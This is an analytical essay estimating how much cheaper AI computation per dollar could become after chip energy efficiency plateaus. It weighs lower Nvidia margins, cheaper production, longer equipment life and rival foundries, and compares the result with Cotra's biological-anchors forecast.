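The other estimates in the table follow one generation or one process at a time, so shrinking affects them much less. Memory makers sometimes move a chip of the same capacity to a smaller process, so the DRAM figures may include a little of this effect. Neither study had data on costs. Irwin and Klenow inferred costs from DRAM prices and the market shares of 32 companies. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) used 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about the wafers they ordered.

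The second study's estimates vary widely depending on how it treats latecomers. Chinese foundries started selling 90 nm wafers at lower prices than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries had first charged, then cut those prices slowly. They seem to have learned little if only a foundry's own output counts as experience. But if they could also learn from earlier producers abroad, their low starting prices reflect learning too, and the estimated learning rate rises to 22.3%.

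Suppose a process has been in steady production for two years and continues at the same yearly output. Its cumulative output will be five times as large by year 10 and ten times as large by year 20.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Total fall by year 10 | Total fall by year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 10% | 14% |
| 12.4% | 26% | 36% |
| 22.3% | 44% | 57% |

Growing production would bring these savings sooner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an estimate that the output of AI chips could multiply by 1.3 to 2 each year until 2030. At those rates, cumulative output would eventually double every 1 to 2.6 years.

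The bottom row is probably too optimistic for TSMC. The 22.3% applies when a supplier doubles a broad stock of experience, which includes part of its output from other processes and part of other countries' output. TSMC could double its output from one process without doubling that stock. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* also finds that DRAM makers learn most at the start of a product's life, and a process in its second decade is well past that stage.

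Yields also can't rise above 100%, and about 60% of the B200's dies already work. A DRAM maker that raises its yield from 10% to 90%, by contrast, gets nine times as many working chips from each wafer. Perfect dies and packaging would lower the B200's production cost from $6,400 to about $4,800, which would save the owner 2.6% a year. High-bandwidth memory may have more room to improve. The middle of TrendForce's 2024 range for the yield of its vertical wiring step is 50%, and raising that to 90% would produce 1.8 times as much memory from the same wafers.

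A plateau would also help because manufacturers would no longer have to start over with each new process. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM helped significantly with the next in only two of seven cases. Companies can also lose knowledge when they move a new process out of the plant where they developed it. With a settled process, they could keep what they had learned and use it in every new factory.

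### What happens when a process gets old

A new chip factory costs on the order of $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). In CSET's model of wafer prices, the investment is $16,746 for each 5 nm wafer of yearly capacity. Written off over five years, that adds about $3,350 to the cost of each wafer. If TSMC earns its company-wide gross margin of 66% on a $17,000 wafer, the wafer costs about $5,800 to make. More than half of this cost would disappear once TSMC had written off the equipment. This estimate depends on CSET's investment figures, which are disputed.

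But lower costs don't lead directly to lower prices. TSMC began mass production at 5 nm in 2020, so it has probably written off its oldest machines for that process. Yet it raised prices on all its advanced processes in 2026. As long as customers want more wafers than TSMC can make, it can keep the savings as profit.

In a competitive market, wafer prices would still have to cover replacement machines. If equipment lasted 15 years and investors earned a 10% return, the investment would cost about $2,200 per wafer, and a 5 nm wafer could sell for around $4,600. That would save about $800 on a B200, or 1.3% of its owner's yearly cost. Around nine tenths of the saving would come from lower profit for TSMC.

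Wafer prices can fall after a process launches, as they did for older processes. Goldberg and colleagues plotted the prices of 90 nm and 50–89 nm wafers, and both started high and then fell. In Taiwan and Japan, which led in both size ranges, the 90 nm price dropped rapidly in the first few years.

Revenue per wafer has fallen at several companies that mostly sell older processes. eeNews Analog's *TSMC ramps revenue per wafer, other foundries dip* reports that from 2014 to 2019, it fell by 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC, a Taiwanese rival of TSMC, and 19% at SMIC, China's largest foundry. At SMIC's rate, revenue per wafer would fall by about a third in ten years. SMIC was adding newer and more expensive processes during this period, which raised its average, so the price of any one type of wafer probably fell faster.

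TSMC kept its average revenue per wafer up by selling wafers that other foundries couldn't make. In 2018, the research firm IC Insights expected TSMC to be the only one of the four largest foundries with higher revenue per wafer than in 2013, according to Design & Reuse's *Advanced Technology Key to Strong Foundry Revenue per Wafer*. The firm put TSMC's average at $1,382 and UMC's at $715. If new processes stopped arriving, TSMC would have no newer wafers to offset falling prices on its older ones. But a one-third fall in the price of the B200's wafers would save only about $360 per chip.

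### How quickly could rivals catch up?

*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, an essay on the blog Splitting Infinity, argues that a halt in progress would end the monopolies in chipmaking. Almost any country can get chip technology that is about ten years old, because the trade secrets have spread, the equipment is for sale and experienced engineers can be hired. If the best chips stopped improving, everyone would catch up in about ten years, and competition would push prices down. According to the essay, this will happen in perhaps 30 years. Its main evidence for the ten-year lag is that China leads the world in making older types of chips but still can't make the most advanced ones.

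For processes that use widely available equipment, ten years may be too long. SMIC began making 45 nm chips in early 2012, a little over three years after TSMC, according to Evertiq (2014). By 2023, it was making 7 nm processors for Huawei's phones, five years after TSMC began mass production at 7 nm.

Latecomers also benefit from other companies' experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made in another country. But foreign foundries have often made more than seven times as many wafers in total, so a latecomer can gain more from their experience than from its own. This depends on foreign companies being willing to share what they know. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they use this to explain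 why China has struggled to make the most advanced chips.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the hardest part to copy. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, and export controls have kept it from selling any to China. SMIC made its 7 nm chips with older machines that print the finest patterns in several passes. This adds steps and makes defects more likely, so a rival can match a process and still have higher costs. Chipmakers began using EUV in mass production only around 2019, about 13 years after ASML delivered its first experimental machines in 2006.

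Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but hadn't yet produced working chips. If China took as long as ASML did to get from a prototype to mass production, it would succeed in the late 2030s. It might be faster, since its engineers know that the method works. Conventional chips could reach their efficiency limit between the mid-2030s and the early 2040s, and it seems plausible that China will have caught up by ten years after that. But the essay's general rule is weak evidence that it will.

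China might also compete without the newest processes. *Defying Moore* argues that accelerators built at 12 nm could match or beat Nvidia's A100 and H100 if designers specialized them more closely for AI. It estimates that moving from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up typical language-model work by at most 2.9 times, because memory speed limits much of that work. But energy use is a serious obstacle. The article estimates that a 12 nm circuit uses about 2.3 times as much power as its 5 nm equivalent. If an accelerator needed 2.3 times as much energy per operation as today's, power-related costs alone would be about 65% of what an operation costs now. Better design could reduce energy use, but a company with access to 5 nm could use the same design and need less energy.

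Even successful competition in manufacturing might not save buyers much. Byrne, Kovak and Michaels (2017), in *Quality-Adjusted Price Measurement*, found that Chinese foundries charged 17% less on average than Taiwanese ones for otherwise identical wafers, and that the gap narrowed as a process aged. A 17% discount on the B200's wafers would save about $190 per chip. Most of the profit on a B200 goes to Nvidia, so rival factories would lower prices much only if they also helped other designers compete with Nvidia.

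### Growth has made components more expensive

Larger scale has recently raised prices. Memory and AI servers became more expensive in 2026. If high-bandwidth memory reaches the $30 per gigabyte forecast for 2027, a B200 will cost $3,500 more to make, over twice what eliminating defects in dies and packaging would save.

The shortage has moved from packaging to memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging limited production, and four American chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, according to Epoch AI. TSMC then expanded, and the four designers' share fell to between 80% and 85%. Memory became the bottleneck in 2025. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024 alone. American export controls then closed off that market, but the four designers' demand grew so quickly that they used nearly all of the world's supply by the second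 half of 2025. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines to equip them.

Advanced logic has been easier to get. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid makers of phones and PCs for more. Epoch AI expects this to become harder as Nvidia's Rubin and other new accelerators move to 3 nm. *Measured from the feed* (2026), which models the growth of AI-generated video, argues that AI companies already use most of the supply of packaging and memory, so further growth depends on new factories.

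A chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report concludes that limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, provided investment continues. One reason is that a leading AI company can buy a larger share of the available chips. This leaves fewer for everyone else, so the largest training runs could keep growing even while computing became more expensive.

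Skilled labor is another limit. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt argue that shortages of skilled people make it unlikely that expanding manufacturing alone will provide more than 10³⁶ FLOPs in total by 2034. By comparison, a fleet of 15 million B300s running at 40% of peak would do about 8.5 × 10²⁹ 8-bit operations in a year. If its capacity grew 2.6-fold every year until 2034, the total would still be several hundred times below the limit. Negele and colleagues also consider a significant expansion plausible. A shortage of workers could slow the opening of individual factories, but their result doesn't show that it will keep prices high.

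### Are the shortages temporary?

Individual shortages have eased before. Sellers charged $30,000 to $40,000 for an H100 in 2023, when packaging was scarce, and about $26,000 in 2025. The price fell partly because packaging capacity grew and partly because newer chips came out. Memory prices have risen and fallen sharply for decades, and nothing about the current shortage suggests that memory has become permanently harder to make.

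But the overall scarcity could last as long as demand keeps growing faster than companies expect. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the world's computing capacity would increase 18-fold in the three years it takes to build a chip factory quickly. Manufacturers have to decide years ahead how much of that growth to plan for, risking shortages that raise prices if they build too little and losses on idle factories if they build too much. Nvidia and SK Hynix both expect shortages to last into 2028 or beyond.

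A plateau in energy efficiency could make shortages worse at first. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the number of chips in the largest systems has grown 1.6-fold a year, while the chips themselves have also become faster. If chips stopped getting faster, companies would need 2.6 times as many each year to keep total capacity growing at its recent rate. By the study's estimate, chip production could grow only 1.3-fold to twofold a year until 2030.

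After growth slowed, existing factories could produce a glut. If the number of accelerators in use were stable, keeping each one for 15 years instead of five would cut yearly purchases by two thirds. Manufacturers would then have far more capacity than they needed and would probably cut prices to keep their factories busy, as memory makers did in 2023. For a few years, components could sell for less than the full cost of making them.

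## How much would all the sources give together?

A dollar would buy about 2.3 times as much computation at Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site if Nvidia's gross margin fell to 50%, hardware cost half as much to make, and owners used it for ten years instead of five. Cautious assumptions give 1.7 times and generous ones 2.7. The most complete published breakdown implies eight times, which might be possible for hardware alone but almost certainly not for the whole data center.

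### Cotra's 144-fold forecast

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI (AI that changes the economy on a very large scale), which required a forecast of FLOP per dollar. Lennart Heim's summary in *Transformative AI and Compute* lists five improvements that together could make computation 144 times cheaper in about 20 years.

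| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Research costs spread over a longer time | 2 |
| Purchase price spread over a longer time, because chips become obsolete later | 2 |
| Economies of scale, specialization and closer optimization | 2 |
| All five multiplied | 144 |

Heim thinks hardware will "first get better and then get cheaper". As long as engineers can improve chips, companies keep paying for new designs and replacing old equipment. Once designs settle, the same performance costs less. The first two factors multiply to 18 and mostly depend on doing more operations per joule, so they would be used up by the time energy efficiency plateaus. The other three multiply to 8.

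Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasoning for the factor of 6 from her report. Moving data accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of a GPU's cost, and Cotra thought that bringing this closer to the cost of arithmetic could make chips three times cheaper. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would give another factor of two. The factor of three looks a little high. If moving data accounts for 75% of the cost and arithmetic for 25%, reducing the cost of moving data to that of arithmetic would only halve the total. To cut the total to a third, the cost of moving data would have to fall by almost 90%.

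Even so, chips have already achieved much of the technical gain. Cotra's reference chip was Nvidia's V100, which cost about $10,000 and performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A B200 costs $30,000 and performs 2,250 trillion. That is six times as many per dollar of purchase price, or 12 times as many if the B200 uses 8-bit numbers. Cotra expected an 18-fold gain from transistors and chip design together.

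Cotra called her hardware forecasts the "most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the estimates in the report, because she hadn't read the industry's technical forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts. She trusted her forecasts most up to about 2040. Beyond the 144-fold gain, she expected further progress from inventions nobody could yet foresee and from other kinds of hardware, such as optical computers. Her main forecast levels off only after a millionfold improvement, so most of that improvement depends on those possibilities.

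In 2022, she corrected her starting point. The A100, released in late 2020, did two to three times as much work per dollar as the V100. Big companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and chips ran at about half their peak speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections raise the starting FLOP per dollar by a factor of 6 to 14.

The corrected forecast has held up fairly well. Hadshar puts it at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per dollar for 2025. A GB300 running at 40% of its peak does 2.7 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per dollar, or half as many at 16 bits. A group of forecasters with strong track records had predicted only 7 × 10¹⁷ for 2024, though they used retail prices. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) also judges Cotra "pretty close" on the price of computation and far too low on algorithmic progress. But these comparisons only cover the phase in which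 chips get better. Nobody has been able to check the factor of 8, because the plateau hasn't arrived yet.

### Why the factors can't simply be multiplied

The three factors of two apply mostly to hardware, so together they would not cut the whole bill by a factor of eight. At Epoch AI's site, hardware costs $5.8 billion a year and everything else costs $2.7 billion. Making the hardware eight times cheaper would lower its cost to $0.7 billion and leave the rest unchanged. The total would fall from $8.5 billion to $3.4 billion, a factor of 2.5.

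Some of the factors also overlap. Spreading research costs over more years is one way for Nvidia's margin to fall, so it can't be counted again on top of a lower margin. The saving is also small. Zuhair reports in *Jim Keller Criticizes NVIDIA’s Blackwell’s $10 Billion R&D Cost* that Keller, who runs the rival chip company Tenstorrent, thinks Nvidia could have developed Blackwell for $1 billion. Even if he is right and Nvidia had passed on the whole saving, a data center's owner would pay only about 3% less per year.

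Multiplying the estimates from earlier sections would repeat this mistake. Taken separately, cutting Nvidia's margin to 50% gives 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, halving all hardware costs gives 1.5 times as much, and using the equipment for ten years gives 1.4 times as much. These multiply to 2.9, but the three changes together give only 2.3. Including another factor of 1.4 for custom chips, which save money mainly by avoiding the same margin, would raise the product to 4.1. That is more than the maximum of 3.6, which an owner would get if hardware and upkeep were free.

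### The combined calculation

A site with one gigawatt of computing equipment holds about 575,000 accelerators. Its servers and networks cost $24.2 billion, or $42,000 per accelerator. Nvidia receives $30,000 of that for the B200 module, and the other $12,000 pays for CPUs, boards, cooling and networks.

**Margin.** Nvidia lowers its gross margin from 79% to 50%, close to AMD's in 2024. A module that costs $6,400 to make then sells for $12,800 instead of $30,000. The price of the site's hardware falls by 41%:

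> $24.2 billion − 575,000 × ($30,000 − $12,800) ≈ $14.3 billion

Next, the module and the other hardware components become half as expensive to make, and sellers keep the same percentage margins. This lowers the cost of hardware to $7.2 billion.

**Equipment life.** Owners use the hardware for ten years instead of five. At 7% interest, the capital recovery factor falls from 0.24 to 0.14.

Electricity, buildings and upkeep keep their present costs throughout.

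| After this step | Hardware price | Yearly cost of the site | Cumulative gain | Electricity's share | Electricity and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $24.2 billion | $8.5 billion | 1.0 | 7% | 28% |
| Margin of 50% | $14.3 billion | $6.1 billion | 1.4 | 10% | 39% |
| Component costs halved | $7.2 billion | $4.4 billion | 1.9 | 13% | 54% |
| Ten years of use | $7.2 billion | $3.7 billion | 2.3 | 16% | 64% |

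The cost of hardware per year falls by a factor of 5.7, but the owner gets only 2.3 times as much computation per dollar. Electricity alone is still less than a sixth of the bill after all three steps. Heim notes that energy could become the dominant cost once hardware stops improving and gets cheaper, which is true only if "energy" includes the buildings and equipment that deliver the power.

Halving component costs is the most demanding of the three assumptions. Better engineering could bring the cost of a B200 down to about $4,800 without reducing its memory. Reaching $3,200 would also require TSMC and the memory makers to give up roughly two thirds of their remaining profit on the chip. That could happen in a glut, but it is a lot to expect permanently. If only the module became cheaper to make, the final gain would be 2.0 instead of 2.3.

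If a chip costs $3,200 to make, a 50% margin leaves Nvidia $3,200 per chip, just above the roughly $3,000 it needs for research and capital at today's sales. If Nvidia instead kept today's dollar profit per module and passed on only the fall in production cost, the module would sell for $9,600 and the total gain would be a factor of 2.1.

### Cautious and generous inputs

In the cautious case, Nvidia keeps a 60% margin, as Intel did for most of the 2010s. Hardware becomes a quarter cheaper to make, which better engineering could probably achieve for the module. Owners use the hardware for seven years.

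The generous case combines a 32% margin, production costs two thirds lower and a 15-year life. Cutting the B200's production costs by two thirds would require every engineering saving described earlier, including a third less memory, and would leave its suppliers with almost no profit. Nvidia would also have only about $1,000 per chip left for research and capital, so it would have to keep its designs in production much longer or sell many more chips of each design.

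| Case and step | Yearly cost of the site | Cumulative gain | Electricity's share | Electricity and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: margin of 60% | $6.6 billion | 1.3 | 9% | 36% |
| Cautious: components a quarter cheaper | $5.6 billion | 1.5 | 11% | 43% |
| Cautious: seven years of use | $4.9 billion | 1.7 | 12% | 48% |
| Generous: margin of 32% | $5.7 billion | 1.5 | 10% | 42% |
| Generous: components two thirds cheaper | $3.7 billion | 2.3 | 16% | 65% |
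| Generous: 15 years of use | $3.1 billion | 2.7 | 19% | 76% |

Hardware costs less than half as much per year under the generous assumptions as under the central ones, but the gain rises only from 2.3 to 2.7 because electricity and buildings already make up most of the bill by then. If the price of electricity rose to the 15 cents per kilowatt-hour that Bernstein assumes, the cautious gain would shrink from 1.7 to 1.6.

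Cheap hardware would also let owners run chips more slowly to save energy. In the central case this is barely worthwhile, lowering the cost of an operation by about 2%. In the generous case it lowers the cost by 6% and raises the gain to 2.9.

The starting figures matter about as much as the assumptions. The next table applies the central case's 5.7-fold fall in yearly hardware costs to other published estimates, using the recovery factors from Epoch AI's model. The second row uses Epoch AI's estimate per gigawatt of server power. The third uses Foxconn's estimate that a site would need 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each and $1.3 billion of electricity a year, as reported in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The last uses Nvidia's range of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity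 actually cost*, and assumes that $14 billion of that pays for buildings and power equipment.

| Starting estimate | Hardware | Buildings and power equipment | Gain in the central case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's one-gigawatt model | $24 billion | $14 billion | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, per gigawatt of servers | $30 billion | $14 billion | 2.5 |
| Foxconn's Vera Rubin site | $32 billion | $15 billion | 2.3 |
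| Nvidia's range | $36–46 billion | $14 billion | 2.7–3.0 |

Foxconn's hardware and electricity are both more expensive than in Epoch AI's model, and the two differences roughly cancel. Nvidia's range gives the largest gains because more expensive hardware leaves more to save. Nvidia was probably describing future systems, and it has an interest in a high figure because it presents these totals to show investors how much it could sell.

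### Could the total reach eight?

Cotra's eightfold gain is optimistic but not absurd for hardware alone, since yearly hardware costs fall 5.7-fold in the central case and 13-fold in the generous one. An eightfold gain for the whole site would cut the yearly bill to $1.06 billion. Electricity and buildings cost $2.39 billion today, so their cost would have to fall by more than half even if the hardware and upkeep were free.

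If hardware still costs something, the power-related costs have to fall much further. The next table starts from the generous case and adds every large saving on buildings, electricity and upkeep that seems at all plausible.

| Added change | Yearly cost of the site | Cumulative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Generous case | $3.1 billion | 2.7 |
| Construction 40% cheaper, as in China | $2.4 billion | 3.5 |
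| Buildings last 30 years | $2.0 billion | 4.2 |
| Perfectly steady power draw | $1.8 billion | 4.7 |
| Electricity a third cheaper | $1.6 billion | 5.2 |
| Upkeep halved | $1.5 billion | 5.8 |

The second change may follow most naturally from a plateau. Epoch AI's recovery factor of 0.13 for buildings corresponds to a life of about 11 years at 7% interest, or 14 at 9%. Owners now have to refit or replace data centers partly because each new generation of racks needs more power and different cooling. If racks stopped changing, a building could serve several sets of chips. Over 30 years at 7%, the recovery factor would be 0.08, making the same building 38% cheaper per year. The full saving is unlikely because batteries, pumps and chillers wear out sooner than walls and substations.

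Even after all these changes, the site costs $0.4 billion a year too much for an eightfold gain. The remaining hardware costs $0.45 billion, so it would have to become nearly free to close the gap on its own. An eightfold gain at fixed energy efficiency therefore requires something outside these scenarios, such as electricity at a small fraction of today's price and very cheap buildings to deliver it.

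An eightfold gain is easier to reach from a higher starting price. Cotra originally used the rental price of a chip, which she later judged to be two to three times what big companies paid. Moving from that price to the central case would give 4.6 to 6.9 times as much computation per dollar, and moving to the generous case would give up to eight times as much. But her 2022 correction already includes the discount for big buyers, so counting that discount as a future saving would count it twice.

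Today's renters could gain more than owners for the same reason. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that renting computing capacity costs roughly $10 billion per gigawatt a year. Based on Epoch AI's cost figures, the cloud company would keep 15% of that rent if he meant a gigawatt of computing equipment, and 39% if he meant a gigawatt of total site power. If a cloud company now keeps 40% of the rent as profit and competition removed all of it, the central estimate of its customers' gain would be 3.8 times. If it kept the same percentage, they would gain 2.3 times, as owners do.

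The rental formula, which includes the value that chips lose as newer ones come out, also starts from a higher cost, $13.6 billion a year. With this formula, the central case gives a gain of 3.8. Even if hardware and upkeep were free, the gain would be 5.7, so here too a gain of eight would require power-related costs to fall.

### Changing the order of the steps

The total saving doesn't depend on the order of the changes, but the amount attributed to each one does. A lower margin saves $2.4 billion a year when hardware is expensive and owners replace it after five years. If hardware already costs half as much to make and lasts ten years, the same cut saves only $0.7 billion a year. The next table gives the yearly saving from each step in the central case. Its last column averages each saving over all six possible orders, which divides the total more fairly.

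| Change | Saving if it comes first | Saving if it comes last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin cut to 50% | $2.4 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Component costs halved | $2.9 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Ten years of use | $2.4 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion |

The averages add up to $4.8 billion, the difference between today's bill of $8.5 billion and the final $3.7 billion. By this measure, the three changes are similarly important. A forecaster who listed margins first would probably see Nvidia's profit as the main obstacle to cheap computing, while one who listed them last would think it hardly mattered.

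A 40% fall in construction costs saves $0.7 billion a year whenever it comes. Today that would give the owner 1.09 times as much computation per dollar, but after the three hardware steps, when the whole bill is much smaller, it would give 1.24 times as much. Companies therefore have fairly little reason to economize on buildings while chips are expensive, and much more reason once chips are cheaper.

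In practice, the changes would probably overlap. Nvidia's margin could fall before energy efficiency stalls, if the shortage ends or rivals catch up. Component prices could also fall at any time. Longer equipment life best fits Heim's "first better, then cheaper" because it depends on the plateau in efficiency.

### How many years of progress is that?

A one-time gain G equals this many years of progress at a yearly growth rate g:

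> years = ln G ÷ ln(1 + g)

The table uses three annual growth rates. The 49% rate is the recent growth in FLOP per dollar of purchase price. The 40% rate is close to the longer records for machine-learning chips and for Nvidia's best GPUs. The 32% rate comes from Cotra's assumption that prices would halve every 2.5 years.

| Case | Gain | At 49% a year | At 40% a year | At Cotra's 32% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
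| Cautious | 1.7 | 1.4 years | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| Central | 2.3 | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | 3.0 years |
| Generous | 2.7 | 2.5 years | 3.0 years | 3.6 years |
| Generous, plus all the savings on buildings, electricity and upkeep | 5.8 | 4.4 years | 5.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Cotra's last three factors | 8 | 5.2 years | 6.2 years | 7.5 years |

The first two rates describe purchase prices, while the gains are in yearly cost, but this makes little difference. If FLOP per dollar of hardware grows by 49% a year, and power-related costs per operation fall in line with a 40% yearly rise in energy efficiency, total FLOP per dollar grows by about 46% a year. The central gain would then equal 2.2 years of progress.

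The forecasters in Hadshar's comparison expected much slower progress, with prices halving every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050. At that pace, the central gain would equal almost five years of price declines. Prices have so far fallen faster than either they or Cotra predicted, so the conversions that give fewer years seem to fit the recent past better.

The phase in which chips get cheaper is short compared with the one in which they become more energy-efficient. At 40% a year, the central gain would take 2.5 years, while Ho and colleagues' central estimate of a roughly 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency would take about 16 years to reach.

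Owners would also get the savings more slowly than these conversions suggest, because new rivals and factories take years to appear. If the central gain arrived evenly over 15 years, FLOP per dollar would grow by about 6% a year, or by about 9% a year if it arrived over ten.
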